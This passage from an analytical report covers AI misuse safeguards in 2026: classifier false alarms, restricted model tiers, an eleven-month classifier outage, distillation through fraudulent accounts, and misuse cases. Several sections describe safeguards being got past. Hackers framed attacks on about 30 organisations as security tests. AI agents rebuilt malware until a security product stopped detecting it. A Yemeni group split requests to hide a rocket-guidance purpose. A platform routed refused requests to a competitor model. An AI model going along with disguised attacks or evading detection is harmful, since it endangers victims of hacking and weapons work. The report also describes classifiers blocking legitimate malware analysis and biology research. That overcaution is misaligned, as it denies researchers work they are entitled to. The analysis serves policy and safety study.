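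A second check of flagged activity can remove many false alarms, but it may also remove correct ones. Anthropic uses two stages to monitor what AI models do inside the company. According to thezvi, the second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two categories it also discards most of the cases the first stage correctly flagged.

Developers can also reduce false alarms by limiting a filter to a few subjects. Suppose only 1.2 million of the users ever ask about dangerous biology, and all 1,200 malicious users are among them. The same filter, used only on these people, would still flag 1,188 malicious users but only about 1,200 innocent ones, so about half of those flagged would be malicious.

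Real filters probably do worse than this, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question. If the filter flagged 10% of the innocent people who asked about dangerous biology, it would flag about 120,000 of them, and only one in 100 flagged people would be malicious.

In the example, the filter also checks each person only once, whereas a classifier checks every exchange. If each harmless request had an independent 0.1% chance of setting it off, someone who sent 1,000 requests a year would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Having the classifier block one answer therefore makes more sense than having it close the account.

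### What legitimate researchers lose

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four groups. They are meant to block everything in the most dangerous group, which includes writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water supplies. They also block "high-risk dual use", such as breaking into a system to test its defences or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Security professionals do these things every day, but Anthropic says it will block such requests until it is better at giving access only to people it knows are legitimate.

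The other two groups are mostly defensive. Anthropic wants to allow many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, but it still blocks a large fraction of them as what it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers miss fewer dangerous requests but block more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

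Even benign work can fall inside the margin. Anthropic's list of benign work includes taking malicious software apart to see how it works, yet Claude blocked this work when Hugging Face was investigating the attack on its systems in July.

Biologists and chemists lose access too. *Behold Mythos!*, a review of the June models, says Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry. Anthropic's list of permitted security uses is less restrictive, but thezvi calls the biological classifiers "draconian". Researchers working on dangerous diseases probably lose the most, because their questions look most like an attacker's.

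Anthropic has since relaxed some of the cybersecurity rules. Any customer can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, whereas Fable 5 was meant to refuse to find flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. Fable 5.1 also blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5 does.

These cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, which are among the crimes people mention most when pollsters ask how AI is unsafe. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of the subjects that these don't cover. But fraud is hard for any filter to catch, as Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example shows.

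### Giving some customers more access

Trusted access partly solves the problem of false alarms, because the developer can judge a customer once, in detail, instead of guessing from each request. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with a small group of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs.

By September Anthropic was offering one model in two versions with identical weights, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has stricter safeguards. Vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which answers more questions about biology and cybersecurity. Life scientists apply for access through one programme. When the model was released, Anthropic planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards soon through another.

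In 2025 Anthropic said that before exempting a customer from its classifiers, its staff checked whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's rules, and how good its information security was. The security check matters because an honest laboratory with weak security could let a dishonest outsider in. But checking an organisation doesn't reveal the intentions of everyone who works there. It also favours established companies over independent researchers, who may be just as honest but have less evidence to offer.

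OpenAI takes a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, giving the public a cautious version and opening its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers first.

Anthropic also offers a compromise between the two versions of its model. Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs for people to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it, which gives them much of the defensive benefit without direct access to Mythos 5.1, so they can't ask the model to do whatever they like.

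### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Restricted access failed almost immediately in at least one case. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that outsiders were using Mythos Preview, citing documents and one unnamed person. SiliconANGLE (2026) said screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread further.

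Anthropic confirmed in its August Risk Report that a few data-labelling contractors had used the model without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, and that the version the contractors could access had no classifiers to block help with biological weapons.

The two accounts may describe the same event, since both involve contractors, a supplier's systems and about two weeks in April, but they differ on how the people got in. Either way, Anthropic has confirmed that people outside the approved group used its most restricted model, and that the company didn't discover this on its own.

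Anthropic reviewed the records and considers the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors were probably not working on biological weapons, and would worry much more that someone used the access to copy the model's abilities.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic also disclosed a much larger failure involving contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons didn't block anything on the systems through which contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody received a warning.

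Anthropic had left its suppliers to vet these people. It now says many suppliers "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its term for the danger that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic admits that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the suppliers.

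After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from authorised attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. As in the invented example, a search for very rare behaviour mostly turned up innocent people.

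Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the danger, partly because most of the conversations were short and making a weapon would take repeated help over weeks. thezvi doubts that short conversations are so safe, since someone with one problem left to solve might need only one good answer. The review is fairly reassuring about what these contractors did, but it could have missed someone who disguised their purpose well.

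The failure is more worrying than anything the review found. The classifiers weren't blocking anything, so nobody had to evade them, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice. The company says the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. It also raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic says it published these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable.

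### How copying works through ordinary accounts

Distillation is hard to stop because the copier doesn't need to ask for anything dangerous. Someone who wants to copy a model's programming ability can send it thousands of ordinary programming problems, which contain nothing that a classifier for weapons or malicious software is meant to detect.

Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, said in testimony for a House hearing in April 2026 that Chinese developers do this through fraudulent accounts. Lawfare reports that Google described one attack on its Gemini models that involved 100,000 queries. Spread across 1,000 accounts over 50 days, that would be two queries a day per account, fewer than many honest customers send.

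Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the copier obtains roughly 10,000 or more conversations and uses them to noticeably improve another model at programming, hacking or biology. Conversations that show how the original model reaches its answer are the most useful for training the other model, which can then learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic therefore gives customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, it also had a smaller model shorten many of the notes that Fable 5 writes between steps of a task.

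To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on real conversations with and without the defences. The defences clearly reduced how much these models improved at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get around them. Because the defences hide some of how the model reached its answer, honest customers also have a harder time checking it.

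### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies had probably done so with the Chinese government's knowledge.

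CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling such campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy. That claim is harder to establish than the copying itself. Billions of tokens are few compared with all the text a frontier model learns from, so the companies must have done much of the work themselves. But good examples of reasoning and programming can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text, so copying could still explain much of their recent progress.

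The accusation of copying is fairly credible, because several American developers have made it and each can see its own customers' accounts. But they all compete with the Chinese companies, and outsiders can't check their records. ASIS International quotes an analyst, Qian, who said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

China's embassy in Washington had already denied similar accusations in the spring, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. That general statement of policy doesn't explain the accounts that American companies say they found. Mahmood points out that DeepSeek described using outside data to improve its R1 model, though using outside data is common and needn't involve false accounts.

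The agencies advised developers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and individual customers who send as many requests as a large business. They also want developers, cloud companies and firms that resell access to share information, because someone trying to copy a model may look harmless to each company if they spread their requests across several.

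AFCEA reports that CISA also recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers so that they learn less. This could work well against a real copier, but it would be unfair to anyone the developer wrongly suspects. A researcher may rely on a slightly worse answer without knowing it was changed, whereas a customer whose request is blocked knows about it and can complain.

### Whether distillation is theft

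American officials and developers often describe unauthorised distillation as theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said there was "nothing innovative" about systematically copying American companies' work, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. He also argued that there is nothing open about a supposedly open model made this way.

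But distillation isn't theft in the same sense as copying a company's weights, because the copier only receives answers that the company's own service sends out. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to how these companies used it. Mahmood describes the attacks as violations of the developers' terms of service, which is a less serious charge than theft.

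Using false accounts is worse than an ordinary breach of contract. If a company bans customers in a certain country and someone there lies to get access, they have obtained something the company refused to sell them. The White House memo also accuses copiers of using jailbreaks to expose proprietary information, which is closer to stealing a trade secret than asking ordinary questions is.

Critics of the complaint can reply that AI developers also trained their models on other people's work, often without asking. The comparison is partly fair, since in both cases a company learns from material that someone else paid to produce. But Anthropic says its web crawler follows website owners' instructions about what it may collect and doesn't enter password-protected pages. If so, its crawling differs from creating thousands of false accounts to get around a ban, though that difference doesn't settle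 whether writers should have a say in how developers use what they publish.

The word "theft" can lead people to confuse copying a model's abilities with stealing its weights. A report that a Chinese company "stole" Claude's abilities doesn't mean that Anthropic failed to guard its weights, and better security at its data centres wouldn't have prevented the copying. The copiers mostly seem to want a competitive product without paying the full cost of developing it, and they aren't necessarily planning to attack anyone.

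### Whether safeguards survive the copying

A copied model can be dangerous even if the company that made the copy means no harm, because it may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. As with stolen weights, the classifiers and account monitoring stay with the original developer. The copy might learn to refuse some requests if its training material includes refusals, but the copier can easily leave those out.

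The White House has also warned that copying a model can strip away its guardrails. But Kratsios, quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), was concerned about guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Someone could remove those without making the model any more useful to a terrorist.

The original model's safeguards give some indirect protection against misuse of a copy. If the original refuses to explain how to make a biological weapon, the copier can't collect that explanation to train on. This works less well for hacking, because a copy that becomes better at programming may also become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, even if none of the conversations it was trained on were about attacks.

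The company that makes the student model can add its own safeguards, but they offer little protection once it publishes the weights, as Moonshot does.

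## How much harm malicious users have done with AI

Criminals and spies have used AI to steal millions of records and deceive tens of thousands of people. Nobody appears to have carried out a biological attack with its help. It is hard to say how much of the harm is due to AI, because many of these people committed similar crimes before they had it.

The evidence comes from cases of real misuse, tests of models, and trials with people. Cases show that someone did harm, but rarely whether they could have done it without AI. Tests show what a model can do in controlled conditions, even if no criminal has used it that way. Trials compare people who have AI with similar people who don't, so only they directly measure uplift, the extra ability that AI gives people. There are now many cases and tests but few good trials.

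### Spies and data thieves

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies. They got Claude to help by presenting the attacks as legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few high-level decisions, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

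If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could in theory run five to ten times as many attacks. But this campaign succeeded against only a few of its targets, and BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) notes that Claude sometimes made up passwords.

Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which didn't name the victims. The company had "high confidence" that China's government was behind the attacks. The Chinese embassy called the claim "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed it when Fox Business published its story. MeriTalk's *Senators Sound Alarm After First AI-Driven Cyberattack Hits 30 Targets* reports that in December two senators asked the national cyber director which agencies were investigating and whether the hackers had got into any federal systems.

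Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic connects them to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. When a security product detected the spies' malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it.

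The spies took the software behind a drone's vision system, more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and emails from at least eight organisations. Microsoft had described one of their methods, an attack on hotel guests' wifi, in July 2026. Microsoft's description supports part of Anthropic's account, but it doesn't confirm what Claude contributed.

Anthropic also found criminals it suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. They took data belonging to about 200 of another company's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. They also claimed they could control electric car chargers in people's homes, but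 Anthropic doesn't confirm this.

The best evidence of uplift in these cases comes from a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. They then built a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement by name, and filled it with tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data. One person could hardly have done this so quickly by hand.

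The ShinyHunters case is weaker evidence, because the group was already carrying out large thefts before it had help from AI. Anthropic says that none of the attacks relied on an entirely new technique, and that a person directed every step of several of the most serious ones. AI seems mainly to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

### ARTEX and the attacks on American agencies

In July 2026 a Chinese engineer released ARTEX, a free program meant to help organisations test their own security. The user names a target and an objective, and the program divides the work among AI agents. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that criminals adopted it within months. The engineer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

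ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI examined copies that attackers controlled and found that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The Flash models showed no visible safeguards when users described their work as security testing. Most of these attackers would therefore still have had a model to use even if Claude and ChatGPT had perfect safeguards.

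Much of the evidence on ARTEX comes from police and security firms rather than AI developers. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. In a separate attack on South Korean banks, someone combined ARTEX with Claude Code and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

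The number of targets can make an attack sound worse than it was. In October, hackers used ARTEX to target customers of ConnectWise, a software company. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the hackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the FBI statement in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) says only that they tried to log in to that many. The security firm Huntress found at least 162 victims, about 7% of those targeted. Another firm, CrowdStrike, found that Chinese spies had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and broken into at least nine.

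Both victim counts are minimums, since some break-ins go unnoticed. An attacker can do a lot of damage even with a 5% success rate when each attempt costs almost nothing.

On 4 December *The New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used the AI tool ARTEX to break into three American government systems. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* lists them as an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and a system at the Agriculture Department. American officials told the newspaper they were "more confident" than before that China was responsible. China's embassy denied this, and none of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible.

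The harm is also unclear. An official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach exposed no classified information, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. The most concrete damage was at the Agriculture Department, where the attack disrupted the systems that pay farmers, according to Flash.gr's *NYT*. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* says that ARTEX typically tries known flaws that the target hasn't fixed, so fixing them sooner might have stopped it.

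On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said publicly that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving tools like ARTEX, including at federal agencies. It named no victims and blamed no country. So it is well established that hackers are using AI against the American government, but the claim that China used it in these three cases still comes only from unnamed officials.

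### Tests on simulated networks

Most of these attacks used models weaker than the best ones. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the period its report covers. Researchers have to test stronger models to learn what they could do.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, in three of ten attempts. The newer version, tested in May, completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time.

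Other results make it more likely that the improvement is real. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview solved separate expert-level hacking puzzles 73% of the time, and no model could solve any of them before April 2025, according to AISI.

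AISI described its April results cautiously. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes it as saying that the tests were controlled, that testers "explicitly directed" the model to attack and gave it network access, and that the networks were "vulnerable". A real attacker has to find a way in, and some networks may have no weakness the model can use. Real companies also have people and software watching for intruders.

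An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model can complete all 32 steps if nobody interferes, but the defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. It would then finish only about 19% of its attacks (0.95^32). If the chance were 1% per step, it would finish about 72%.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, ARTEX sends so much traffic that it sets off alarms, but it can work too fast for defenders to coordinate a response. The FBI knows of attacks that went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

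The tests can also understate the danger. A criminal can try thousands of organisations and needs to break into only the worst-defended ones, and a skilled person can help the model when it gets stuck. Since weaker models have already broken into real companies, Mythos Preview could probably break into many more. The tests can't show how many, or how much better a criminal would do with it than with ARTEX and a free model.

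### Scams, propaganda and a failed rocket

Many people who say they fear the misuse of AI mean fraud, but its cost is one of the hardest things to measure. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited.

The largest fraud in Anthropic's report involved a Chinese company with more than 20 dating apps. The company promised users real people, but about three in four profiles were Claude playing a character. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters chatted with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to continue. The company hired real people for the video calls that Claude couldn't make.

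Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or up to 94 per victim. At one message a minute, that would take about 39,000 hours, so the company would have needed nearly 500 full-time workers over the two weeks. This suggests that Claude considerably increased what the company could do, although scammers elsewhere have long found cheap labour. Anthropic doesn't say how much money the victims lost, and no outside body seems to have checked its account.

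AI has helped propagandists less than the amount they publish with it might suggest. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but most of those Anthropic found drew little response from real readers. The operations with the widest reach already had state media to broadcast their material, such as a pro-Russian radio station in the Central African Republic.

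Anthropic also banned a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. The group used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software, and split the work up to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. But before the ban, the group had built its own simulation software, which runs without Claude. Closing an account stops further help, but the customer keeps what they have already learned or made.

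### Biological research that could be misused

Anthropic's report includes five cases of people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. Research on what makes a virus dangerous can help people design vaccines as well as weapons. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, which protects them but prevents outsiders from checking its account.

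In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Someone asked for help with a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Anthropic's classifier blocked the exchanges, but the platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days.

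Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used older, weaker models, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help.

In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let this through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also let through most of the work in the last two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

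None of these cases involved a known weapon or attack, and Anthropic says they are not evidence of an imminent threat. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Unlike the malicious loner in Amodei's argument, these users were already experts. They probably gained less from Claude than a novice would, but they had the laboratories and training that a loner lacks, so even modest help could matter more if their government wanted a weapon.

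### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

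The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, so they had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

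The five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

That doesn't mean AI made people less likely to succeed. One more success with AI and one fewer without it would have made the rates 6.5% and 5.3%. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% to succeed with the internet alone and 40% with AI. Because so few did, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

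Other results favoured the AI group, which did better at four of the five tasks. Its biggest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62 times as likely, so AI could also lower the chance of success, but they put the probability that it helps at all at about 86%. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

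The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### Why the trial doesn't settle the question

AI helps much more with biology on a computer than at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult written and programming problems. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also taken. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

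Both studies used some of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the tasks probably explain much of the difference in their results. A good answer to a question about viruses is only part of what someone needs to make a virus. But Zhang and colleagues tested only 57 people, and in their study the models alone often did better than novices using them. As people get better at using AI, its effect in the laboratory could grow.

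Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to novices with four hours' training in using models that are now more than a year old. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and one that gave fewer wrong sequences might have helped many more people finish.

In other ways the trial was easier than real life. The participants didn't have to equip a laboratory, buy dangerous materials or hide from the police. They also did each step separately and never had to complete a whole project. A novice making a weapon would have to do all of this, with or without AI. The trial therefore doesn't show whether current models provide dangerous uplift. A trial with today's models would be much more informative.

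Developers have to rely on judgement to decide whether a model has reached a given threshold of danger. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged that neither had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

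These judgements are partly precautionary. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence on its current models is no longer certain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Being unable to rule out a danger is a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

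Anthropic's CB-1 judgement is compatible with the trial, because even a 1.4-fold increase might count as meaningful help with something so dangerous. Amodei's claim that in mid-2025 models might already have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success fits less well, because tripling is outside the range that Hong and colleagues found for a typical laboratory task, though doubling is within it.

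### How the harm compares

People have used AI to commit fraud, but nobody knows how much harm this has done. Most victims can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them, so police statistics are unlikely to separate AI-assisted fraud from other fraud. AI probably helps scammers mainly by providing cheap labour, which lets them reach more people and makes smaller sums worth stealing.

The evidence of serious harm is strongest for hacking, because victims, police and security firms can confirm break-ins without relying on an AI company. AI very plausibly makes hackers more capable, given how much of the work in an attack is now done by AI agents. But no trial has measured this effect as Hong and colleagues did for biology, and a rise in attacks could have other causes.

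A biological attack could kill far more people than fraud or hacking, but the evidence about it is the most indirect. The lack of known attacks is somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker evidence about the future, since the most capable models are new and an attack might take years to prepare.

The published cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, can't report misuse it fails to detect, and says it publishes notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. No developer can report what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, so company reports probably overstate closed models' share of misuse.

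Almost none of this harm required a stolen model. The people in these cases opened accounts, bought access from resellers, stole other customers' login keys or used models that were already easy to get. But one Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, then tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.
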